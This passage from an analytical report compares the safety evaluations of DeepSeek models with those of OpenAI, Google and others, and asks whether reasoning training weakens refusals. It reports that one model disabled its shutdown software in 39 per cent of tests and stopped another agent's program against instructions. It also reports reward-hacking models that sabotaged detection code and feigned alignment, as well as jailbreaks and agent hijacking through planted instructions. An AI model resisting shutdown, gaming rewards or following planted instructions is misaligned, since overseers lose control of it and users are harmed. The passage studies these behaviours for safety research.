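R1 did worst on what DeepSeek calls harmful behaviour, which includes self-harm, psychological abuse and violations of privacy. It gave unsafe answers to 32.5 per cent of those questions, compared with 5.0 per cent for o1. On illegal and criminal behaviour, the figures were 28.9 per cent for R1 and 12.3 per cent for o1. Guo and colleagues say R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, but this is true only of R1 with DeepSeek's external filter.

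DeepSeek also reports scores on six public benchmarks, where higher is safer. On five of them, which cover dangerous requests, social bias, hostile conversations and over-refusal, R1 averaged 96.1, GPT-4o 96.1 and o1 95.6. On the sixth, HarmBench, the collection that Cisco sampled, the bare R1 scored 35.0, GPT-4o 72.7 and o1 84.0. R1 therefore looks as safe as OpenAI's models on the first five benchmarks but dangerously lax on HarmBench.

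DeepSeek attributes the low score to how R1 handles copyrighted material. For example, R1 tried to supply the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which HarmBench counts as unsafe. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, because a model can lose many points for reproducing copyrighted text, which few people would consider as dangerous as helping with chemical weapons.

Copyright can't explain R1's result in Cisco's test, however. The program succeeded with every request in the sample, so R1's rate would still be 100 per cent without the copyright requests, though its rivals' rates might go up or down. Nor can copyright explain the results of DeepSeek's own test, where intellectual property is only one part of one of the 28 kinds of harm.

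R1's visible chain of thought also lowers its HarmBench score. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought from the judge, the bare model's score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, so in many cases R1 wrote something unsafe while reasoning and then gave an acceptable answer. OpenAI doesn't show users o1's raw chain of thought, so the fairer comparison of final answers is between R1's 58.0 and o1's 84.0. But 35.0 better reflects R1 as people use it, because anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning.

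Language made little difference to how R1 compared with GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues translated their questions into 50 languages, using the full set for common languages and a sample for rarer ones. They gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The bare R1 earned 74.2 per cent of the available points and GPT-4o 75.2 per cent. GPT-4o scored below 60 per cent in two languages and R1 in none. Because a refusal earned most of the points given for a safe answer, this scoring would have favoured a cautious model such as o1, which DeepSeek didn't include.

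### The tenfold gap with o3-mini

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) found a much bigger difference without using search-based jailbreaks. They gave the same 1,260 harmful prompts to a DeepSeek model and to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. They generated the prompts automatically by combining 14 subjects with six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion, with three prompts for each combination. Some prompts referred to recent news, such as the 2024 US elections, to resemble what people were asking at the time. The DeepSeek model gave 151 unsafe replies (11.98 per cent), and o3-mini gave 15 (1.19 per cent).

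For DeepSeek, the researchers tested a distilled version of R1 with 70 billion parameters because their computers couldn't run the full model. The distilled version never went through R1's harmlessness RL. The 12 per cent figure is therefore evidence about a distilled model that many people could run cheaply, and only indirect evidence about R1.

The comparison with OpenAI has a different problem, because OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the prompts, or 44.8 per cent, apparently before they reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues, who had early access to a beta version of o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme, counted these rejections as safe. They acknowledge that they were testing OpenAI's whole system rather than just the model.

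Only 695 prompts reached o3-mini, because a filter blocked the rest. To match the DeepSeek model's 151 unsafe replies, o3-mini would have needed to answer 136 of the blocked prompts unsafely. That is 24 per cent of them, twice the DeepSeek model's failure rate on the whole set. This is possible, since a filter should block the worst prompts, but it seems unlikely for a model that failed on about 2 per cent of the prompts it received.

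The team's earlier work offers a better comparison because it used the same prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o when OpenAI's interface did not block any in this way. Before any manual check, the automated judge flagged 59 replies from GPT-4, 79 from GPT-4o and 161 from the DeepSeek model. Without the filter, the gap is twofold to threefold instead of tenfold, but these OpenAI models are older. GPT-3.5, which is older still, seemed to do worse than the DeepSeek model.

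The counts also don't measure how bad the unsafe replies were. Many of o3-mini's were borderline cases that the researchers had to argue over, while most of the DeepSeek model's were clearly unsafe and often went into excessive detail. The DeepSeek model did worst on financial crime, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech, and did better on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Because it failed mostly on subjects where a detailed answer could help a criminal, it is less safe than the percentage alone suggests.

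### Who decides what is unsafe

All these rates depend on a judge, which is usually another language model. Arrieta and colleagues used GPT-3.5, then read every reply that it had flagged as unsafe or couldn't classify. They confirmed 148 of the 161 flagged replies from the DeepSeek model but only 13 of the 20 from o3-mini. False alarms made up a much larger share of the flagged replies from o3-mini, the safer model. If nobody checks the judge's results, such errors can make a very safe model look considerably worse than it is, while barely changing the score of a poor one.

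The team checked the replies that GPT-3.5 had flagged, but not those it had passed as safe, because there were too many. Some unsafe replies from both models may therefore have been missed. People also disagree about what is unsafe. The researchers, who work in Spain, mention a reply about civilian firearm use that readers in a country with looser gun laws might have found acceptable.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found HarmBench's usual grader, a fairly small Llama 2 model, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to grade answers to their own 1,120 questions, and report that it agreed with people on more than 95 per cent of a sample. An error rate of up to 5 per cent could obscure the difference of about three points between R1 and GPT-4o on plain questions, but it couldn't produce the 74-point difference between R1 and o1 under jailbreaks.

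Some replies are hard to classify because they contain both a warning and the harmful content. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, including versions of DeepSeek and GPT, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. Another 15 per cent of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. A judge that looks only for the language of refusal would count those replies as safe.

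The pilot also found that compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research. They kept the technical content the same and used no jailbreak.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered DeepSeek V4 as well as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. CAISI used 30 malicious cyber requests and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This is a harsher test than picking a jailbreak at random, as DeepSeek did. Because a reply that complies may still be useless to an attacker, CAISI measured how much relevant detail each reply contained as well as whether the model complied. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

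CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without added filters and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters on, to match how people would use them. Users can host V4 on its own but can reach GPT-5.5 only through a service. The comparison is therefore between products, and it can't show which company tuned its model better. CAISI warns that tests run through DeepSeek's own interface might give different results.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models would keep much of their lead without filters. The *aiXamine* ranking includes two models listed as GPT-120B and GPT-20B, evidently OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which scored 91.9 and 87.7 for resistance to jailbreaks. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored above 99, higher than every closed model in the table. R1's score of 51.8 is low even for an open-weight model, although these rivals are newer, and developers of newer models have generally had more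 attacks to learn from.

### DeepSeek's newer models

DeepSeek's later general-purpose models refuse plain harmful requests much more reliably than R1 did. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on six kinds of harmful content, first with direct requests and then with five jailbreak methods. The researchers work mainly at institutes in Beijing. The comparison included models from DeepSeek and Google but none from OpenAI.

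| Model | Attack success rate, direct requests | Attack success rate, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% |

V3.2 complied with direct requests less often than any Gemini model, and with jailbreaks much less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's newer models resisted jailbreaks better than V3.2 did. Gemini 3 Flash complied less often with jailbreaks than with direct requests, perhaps because the attacks made the requests look more suspicious. The percentages for direct requests are consistent with a sample of 300, or 50 per category. In that case, V3.2 would have complied once and Gemini 3 Pro seven times, so the differences for direct requests are small in absolute terms.

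V3.2-Speciale, a version that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was the worst of all 18 models in both columns. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that strengthening the model's reasoning made it less safe. The result at least shows that DeepSeek's models are not equally safe, since two from the same generation differ by a factor of nearly five under attack.

V3.2's respectable 9.6 per cent is only limited reassurance, because it is an average over five attack methods. Such an average can be low even when one widely available method works nearly every time, and an attacker needs only one that works. In May 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), whose attacks on V4 Pro included a jailbreak that somebody had made for V3.2 and posted on social media. It worked on V4 Pro unchanged, with a 100 per cent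 success rate.

V4 Pro's results in that test are the clearest example of a model that is safe with direct requests but unsafe under attack. It blocked every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. Each of three attacks succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time overall, and at least 98 per cent of the time in every subject. The testers estimate that the attacks took a person 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed and capable, which jailbroken replies sometimes aren't.

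Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, though a rate of 99.6 per cent would fit one failure in about 250. They ran all the tests through DeepSeek's official API, so the poor result isn't just a consequence of testing downloaded weights. Either the API had no effective filter or the attacks got past it. But they tested no rival model, so their figures can't show how much worse V4 Pro is than GPT-5.5 or Gemini under the same three attacks.

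*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found many jailbreaks that worked against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse, but none that did so against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's July 2026 assessment found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models. On this rough evidence, DeepSeek is far behind OpenAI and also behind at least one Chinese competitor that releases its weights.

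Attackers sometimes don't need a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found that V4 Pro occasionally refused reverse-engineering tasks (working out how a program functions from its finished code) but did them when asked again, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In a test that records one reply per request, such a refusal would count as a success for the model. CAISI also evaluated V4 Pro in April, but CAISI (2026) reported only on ability and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, so a harmful answer from V4 Pro is likely to be less expert than one from the best American models, if anyone can get those models to give one.

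### When the model acts for itself

An agent can send email, run programs and change files, so it can harm its own user if, instead of the user's instructions, it follows ones planted in the material it reads. Testers call this agent hijacking, and it is a different weakness from complying with a criminal's request. NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole users' login details.

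Testers have also begun to examine whether DeepSeek's agents accept human control. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek had released on 17 October. The model was safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But in 39 per cent of tests in which the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software that was about to shut it down. The figure fell to 2 per cent when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

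The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model usually follows a clear order to accept shutdown and behaves badly without one. But in a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it. Reuters quotes Fangcun's view that under some conditions the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

These results compare V4.1 Flash with its predecessors. The closest comparable evidence on OpenAI's and Google's models is Tong and colleagues' test of responses to human interruption, which doesn't favour the American companies. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and V3.2-Speciale failed to respond properly in 100 per cent of cases, while the ordinary V3.2 failed in 33 per cent and GPT-4o in 11 per cent. These figures need some caution because two other entries in the same column, 0.11 and 0.09, look like fractions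 rather than percentages. If the rest of the column is right, a model can resist jailbreaks and still ignore a person who tells it to stop.

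## Does training for reasoning weaken a model's refusals?

Training for reasoning often weakens refusals, at least in the small and medium-sized open-weight models that researchers can test before and after training. Refusals tend to weaken when a developer fine-tunes a safety-tuned chat model on long worked solutions. RL that rewards only correct answers seems to weaken them less, which counts against the idea that cheap RL made R1 unsafe, though R1 itself is poor evidence on whether reasoning training weakens refusals.

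### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

V3 and R1 come close to being a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody set up as a test but that can serve as one. DeepSeek built both on V3-Base, so they share an architecture and everything learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues put the same questions to both, without external filters:

| Unsafe answers | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, all | 17.6% | 25.2% |
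| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harmful behaviour | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| Questions with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |

Jailbreaks roughly doubled V3's unsafe rate and more than tripled R1's. V3 held up better because it gave more safe answers, not because it refused more. It answered 54.7 per cent of the jailbroken questions safely, compared with 12.2 per cent for R1, and refused only another 8.9 per cent.

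R1 and V3 differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training for reasoning. R1's SFT data included only some of V3's. The two models also went through different RL, and Guo and colleagues don't report how much safety training V3 received. R1 also writes a chain of thought, which gives a judge more text where it might find something harmful. V3 scored 67.0 on HarmBench, and hiding R1's chain of thought closes 23 points of the 32-point gap between the models. It is unclear from the description of the jailbreak test whether the judge saw the chain of thought.

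The comparison shows that DeepSeek's training process for R1 produced a less safe model than its process for V3, but it doesn't show which part of R1's training was responsible.

The gap also shrinks or reverses in other tests. In DeepSeek's 50-language test, V3 earned 75.3 per cent of the points, barely more than R1. On the original Chinese and English questions, V3 would lead by about seven points under the same scoring. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used different jailbreaks, which succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time against R1 and 84.6 per cent against V3. R1 also did better on a broad set of requests drawn from government rules and company policies, but worse on requests for help with cyberattacks and on tests in which the model runs code. DeepSeek's jailbreaks may just have happened to exploit R1's weaknesses.

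Zhou and colleagues found that R1 and V3 both complied with every request to run a simulated phishing conversation, but R1 was better at it. A grader scored R1's social engineering 2.89 out of 5, compared with 2.17 for V3. Stronger reasoning can make a harmful reply more useful to a criminal even when the number of harmful replies stays the same.

### Testing one model before and after

A cleaner comparison is the one that Huang and colleagues made between Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct, a safety-tuned chat model, and three reasoning models that, by their account, other groups had built from it. They also gave each model GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

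| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 58.6% |

s1.1 was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples, yet its share of harmful answers more than tripled. The models that improved most at science also became the most harmful, but three models are too few to establish a rule. Some of the "harmful" questions are mild, such as a request for a Spanish swear word.

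*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the starting point for DeepSeek's distilled model as Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained. If that is right, the distilled model never had the Instruct model's refusals, so the 16.7 per cent is the wrong baseline and the row for DeepSeek's model isn't a before-and-after comparison. All three reasoning models also came from SFT, so the experiment doesn't test RL.

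Later tests of this kind have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The 3-billion-parameter model then complied with 20.3 per cent of 300 harmful prompts, up from 10.0 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter model with 25.3 per cent, up from 13.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same data didn't reproduce the pattern in a larger Qwen model, Google's Gemma 3 or Mistral's Ministral 3.

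Those failures need careful interpretation because Zhu and colleagues counted a case only if safety got worse while reasoning held steady or improved. Ministral failed partly because its reasoning got much worse, and Gemma's safety results were mixed. Still, the safety loss appeared in two models but not in a larger model from the same family, so reasoning training doesn't always cause it.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared the published training stages of OLMo 3, an open family of models. Its developers trained an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model from the same base. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers on two public test sets:

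| Stage | Chat model, SORRY-Bench | Reasoning model, SORRY-Bench | Chat model, AILuminate | Reasoning model, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After RL | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The reasoning model ended up less safe than the chat model, but far safer than the base model. Most of the gap between the reasoning and chat models was already there after SFT, and it narrowed by the end of RL, mainly because the chat model became less safe. Between SFT and RL, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the unsafe rate of both models. The two models were trained on different data throughout, so this comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the one between V3 and R1.

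Two models in Jiang and colleagues' study suggest that a reasoning model's safety depends heavily on its developer's choices. Alibaba's QwQ and NovaSky-AI's Sky-T1 both began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Given 310 harmful requests without jailbreaks, QwQ responded safely 97.1 per cent of the time and Sky-T1 only 51.4 per cent. A model can therefore learn long reasoning and still refuse almost every plain harmful request. Alibaba also made the starting model and may have repeated its safety tuning when training QwQ, though the study doesn't establish this.

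### What distillation removes

DeepSeek released six distilled models, all without R1's harmlessness RL. Guo and colleagues wanted to demonstrate distillation and left further RL to other researchers.

According to Jiang and colleagues' list, five of the six distilled models began as models without safety tuning. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, began as Meta's Llama 3.3, a finished chat model, so it is the only one that can be used to test whether distillation removed existing refusals.

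Zhou and colleagues compared the distilled model with the original Llama. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9 to 46.0 per cent on the broad policy requests, from 27.1 to 22.3 per cent on cyberattacks and from 70.4 to 43.2 per cent in the tests that involved running code. Attacks that plant instructions in text the model reads succeeded 39 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also found a loss of safety when they used GPT-4o to compare 350 pairs of replies. It judged Llama's reply safer in 45.7 per cent of the pairs, and the other 54.3 per cent were ties or wins for the distilled model.

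Zhou and colleagues conclude that the distilled model was less safe than Llama in every test, but in their own jailbreak results, attacks succeeded less often against the distilled model (74.6 per cent) than against Llama (82.1 per cent). Reasoning may have helped a little here, since they saw cases in which reasoning models spotted a hazard in their chain of thought and gave a relatively safe reply. Distillation seems to have made Llama less safe on plain harmful requests, but Llama had little resistance to jailbreaks to begin with.

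The full R1 responded safely to Jiang and colleagues' plain requests 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version and 19.2 per cent for the smallest. Differences in size and starting model explain some of this gap. We would also expect a gap if DeepSeek's brief harmlessness stage made R1 safer, because the company released the six smaller models without that stage.

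### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model to reason also changes the weights that produce refusals, so the model might lose the ability to refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) cites earlier studies in which ordinary chat models lost refusals after training on harmless data. Reasoning models still seem to recognise harmful requests, however. When Yong and Bach asked several of them to label 313 harmful requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time, yet they gave harmful answers to most of the same requests.

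Zhu and colleagues found something similar in their two Qwen models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. After reasoning training, one probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy. Another probe, used to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model still distinguishes harmful requests but no longer acts on that distinction. The result would also fit a model that now chooses whether to refuse later, while it generates its chain of thought.

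They then measured how far training had pushed each layer of the network away from refusal:

*d* = (*h*ₐ − *h*₀) · *S*

Here *h*₀ and *h*ₐ are the layer's activations on a harmful prompt before and after training, and *S* is a unit vector pointing from compliance towards refusal. A negative *d* means the layer has moved towards compliance. In the larger model, *d* averaged −7.08 over the key layers, as the theory predicts. In the smaller one it averaged −0.013, because some layers moved towards compliance and others towards refusal, yet harmful replies still doubled. The theory therefore explains the larger model better than the smaller one.

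Zhu and colleagues found better evidence when they penalised movement along *S* during reasoning training. Both models recovered their safety and kept their reasoning scores, without any safety examples in the training data. This suggests that the damage is specific enough to prevent. Some ordinary forgetting may also happen, since the smaller model lost 11 points on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

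### Refusals in the first few words

Latif and colleagues cite research showing that safety tuning can affect mainly the opening of a reply. An ordinary model that begins by apologizing and refusing tends to keep refusing. A reasoning model begins by working through the request, so its tuning may never take effect. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary models usually refused at once, while R1's decision usually depended on whether its chain of thought raised a safety concern.

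R1's chain of thought was also less safe than its final answers in all four tests where Zhou and colleagues compared them. Under jailbreaks, 18.9 per cent of R1's chains of thought were safe, compared with 33.2 per cent of its answers. In the worst cases, the chain of thought gave harmful details before flagging the problem, and the model then refused. In milder cases, it flagged the problem early and turned to safer ways to help, but still included some relevant information.

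Jiang and colleagues graded the chain of thought and the final answer separately for the whole R1 family. By their figures for plain harmful requests, the answer was unsafe only about 4 per cent of the time after a safe chain of thought, and about 61 per cent of the time after an unsafe one. This doesn't prove that unsafe reasoning caused the unsafe answers, because some requests could be more likely to produce both.

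Jiang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing how much the models reasoned. Answers became safer when the models had to reply without any chain of thought, which fits the idea that safety tuning teaches a model to refuse at the start of a reply. Answers also became safer when the models were forced to reason for much longer than usual. The researchers suspect that a longer chain gives the model more chances to catch its own mistake. If so, unsafe answers are most likely at intermediate lengths, when the model has reasoned enough to get past the refusal but not enough to reconsider.

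Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner version of this test, because users can switch reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes. With reasoning on, unsafe answers rose from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent in the smallest model, from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent in the second smallest, from 16.4 to 18.9 per cent in the third, and from 18.3 to 20.0 per cent in the largest. The increase in the largest model could be due to chance. When they also counted harmful material in the chain of thought, the increase was clear at every size, ranging from 5 to 13 percentage points.

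These increases are much smaller than the 44 points that separate s1.1 from its starting model, so most of the loss in s1.1 probably comes from changes training made to the weights rather than from writing a chain of thought. The comparison isn't exact, because Alibaba trained Qwen3 to work in both modes.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that inducing deeper reasoning in ordinary models made them less safe under every attack tested, an effect it calls "alignment collapse". However, some of its supporting evidence concerns errors on altered logic problems rather than compliance with harmful requests. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that very long reasoning improved safety.

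### Rewards that count only correctness

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that training a model only with rule-based rewards need not make it lose the habit of refusing, even though refusing earns no reward. They support this with a theorem and experiments.

The theorem treats each prompt as having a set of possible lines of response. If training with a penalty for drift runs to its optimum, the new probability of a line *r* is

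*p*(*r*) = *p*₀(*r*) × exp(*g*(*r*)/β) / *Z*

where *p*₀ is the probability before training, *g* is the chance that the line earns the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If *g* is the same for every line, the exponential cancels and nothing changes. A harmful request that earns no reward whatever the model does would be such a case. More generally, safety stays constant as long as the safe lines are no more and no less likely to succeed than the unsafe ones.

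When safety and success are linked, the penalty for drift offers little protection at the settings developers use. Suppose a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, and complying earns a reward of 1 while refusing earns 0. With a penalty weight of β = 1, compliance rises from 10 to about 23 per cent. With β = 0.001, which DeepSeek used for R1, it rises to almost 100 per cent. Cho and colleagues used values of 0.001 and 0.0001, so their guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that safety and success are unrelated.

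The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for algebra and for questions about explosives, so training it on algebra can change how it responds to questions about explosives, even if none appear in training. Only experiments can show how much this matters.

In the experiments, RL on mathematics or code lowered the share of harmful replies by 3 percentage points on average, while SFT on reasoning examples raised it by 25. The average flatters RL somewhat, because the biggest improvements came from a mathematics model that had little safety to lose. The results for a single starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, are more informative. On 1,000 harmful prompts, this happened:

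| Training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Despite the paper's title, RL therefore did some harm to a model with working refusals, but much less than SFT did. A likely reason is that RL reweights answers the model already produces, whereas SFT trains it to imitate answers from another source. The RL runs were also small compared with DeepSeek's, and a longer run might do more damage.

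OLMo 3 is a rough parallel to R1-Zero because its developers also applied RL directly to the base model. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of prompts on SORRY-Bench, compared with 35.1 per cent for the version trained on mathematics, 10.3 per cent for the one trained to follow instructions, and 55.7 per cent for the one trained on general tasks. The mathematics version did slightly worse than the base on AILuminate. Rewarding correct mathematics therefore seems to leave a base model about as unsafe as it was. If the same holds for DeepSeek's models, the rule-based rewards neither destroyed nor created refusals in R1, and the later training stages had to supply them.

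Yong and Bach's results point the other way. Their tests included two families of models trained to reason with RL alone, and these also complied with harmful requests far more often than the models they came from. Yong and Bach used a low threshold for a harmful answer, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which would raise the rates, but for the starting models too. RL on correct answers is probably safer than SFT on long solutions, but nobody has shown that it is harmless at DeepSeek's scale.

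### Reasoning towards compliance

Yong and Bach attribute the weaker refusals to what they call self-jailbreaking, in which a reasoning model produces excuses for complying. The user makes a plainly criminal request without trying to trick the model. The model writes in its chain of thought that the request is illegal, then adds that the user might be a researcher, a novelist or a security tester. In one example, a user asked for help stealing card details from a shop, and the model wrote that the user was probably testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this.

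The pattern appeared in models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's distilled models. The original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60 to 95 per cent of the time. Between 20 and 60 per cent of the harmful answers followed at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, so self-jailbreaking doesn't explain many of the failures. In more than 85 per cent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The usual phrases in the models' excuses didn't appear in the examples used to train s1.1, so the excuses weren't copied from that data.

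Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses influence the model's decision to comply or are a by-product of a decision it has already made. In 102 cases, they stopped the model at the self-jailbreaking sentence and had it write a different one. The excuse raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered an internal measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacement changed neither by more than 0.2. When they artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often. So the excuses do seem to have an effect, at least in the one 7-billion-parameter model that they studied closely.

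However, excuses alone don't make a model comply. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to that model's 1,000 reasoning examples and retrained it. It then refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, though about 37 per cent of its safe replies still had an excuse somewhere in the chain of thought. The model had become less inclined to comply in general, so it could give a charitable explanation for a request and still refuse it.

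Latif and colleagues got a similar but smaller safety benefit by retraining VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on only 30 prompts, half of them harmless. Its unsafe rate fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent, slightly below the 10.5 per cent of the chat model it came from. They tested one model with one training run, and the same AI judge supplied both the training scores and the test results, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But if a few dozen examples can restore most refusals in a small model, a developer saves little money by leaving them out. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, also suggests that a chain of thought can support refusals if the model is trained to use it that way.

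These repairs mostly concern plain requests. A model that has relearned to refuse those may still fail under jailbreaks, as V4 Pro did. R1 fell furthest behind when tested with jailbreaks.

### When a model learns to cheat

Careless RL could also do harm without directly weakening refusals, because reward hacking reinforces cheating. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) investigated whether this habit spreads to other behavior. Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks they knew to be exploitable.

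The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began behaving badly in other ways that nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

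Anthropic also found that the spread could be stopped by preventing the cheating, by making safety training more varied, or by telling the model during training that exploiting the flaw was acceptable in that setting. With this last method the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to the other behaviour, presumably because the model had stopped associating cheating with doing wrong.

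The study deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It also has limited relevance to R1. The reward hacking that DeepSeek reported exploited how a reward model scored answers, a less obvious form of cheating than faking a passed test. R1's coding rewards came from hidden tests, which are harder to exploit than visible ones but can still be exploited. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 covers harmful questions and jailbreaks, but not sabotage by an agent.

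## Does safety tuning make a model less capable?

Safety tuning often lowers a reasoning model's scores in mathematics, science and programming, but how much depends on the method. In published experiments, the average loss ranges from nothing to almost 40 percentage points. Training on blunt, identical refusals lowers scores the most, while more careful methods usually lower them by a few points at most. Many of these careful methods also make the model start refusing harmless requests.

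### Measuring the safety tax

The idea that safety tuning weakens a model is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of an "alignment tax", the possibility that an aligned model is weaker than the raw model it came from. OpenAI reported such a tax in its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. RL on human preferences lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, and OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RL. Huang and colleagues coined the term "safety tax" for this tax in reasoning models.

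*SAVeR²* defines the tax by counting only losses in the reasoning score *J*:

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

If a model averages 63 before safety tuning and 56 afterwards, the tax is 7. If its score rises, the tax is zero.

Counting only losses when calculating a safety tax can make noise look like lost capability. If a model gains 3 points on one test and loses 3 on another, its average score hasn't changed, but its average tax is 1.5 points because the gain counts as zero. Noise is a problem here because some of the tests are very small. The 2024 AIME, the math competition DeepSeek used to track R1, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. It is safer to compare the average change across several tests, counting gains as well as losses.

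### Blunt refusals

Huang and colleagues took their three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, and tried to make them safer with SFT. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", and a short refusal follows. The other dataset was a sample of SafeChain, by Jiang and colleagues, in which a long chain of thought considers each request before refusing it. For the model called s1.1, the results in per cent were:

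| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

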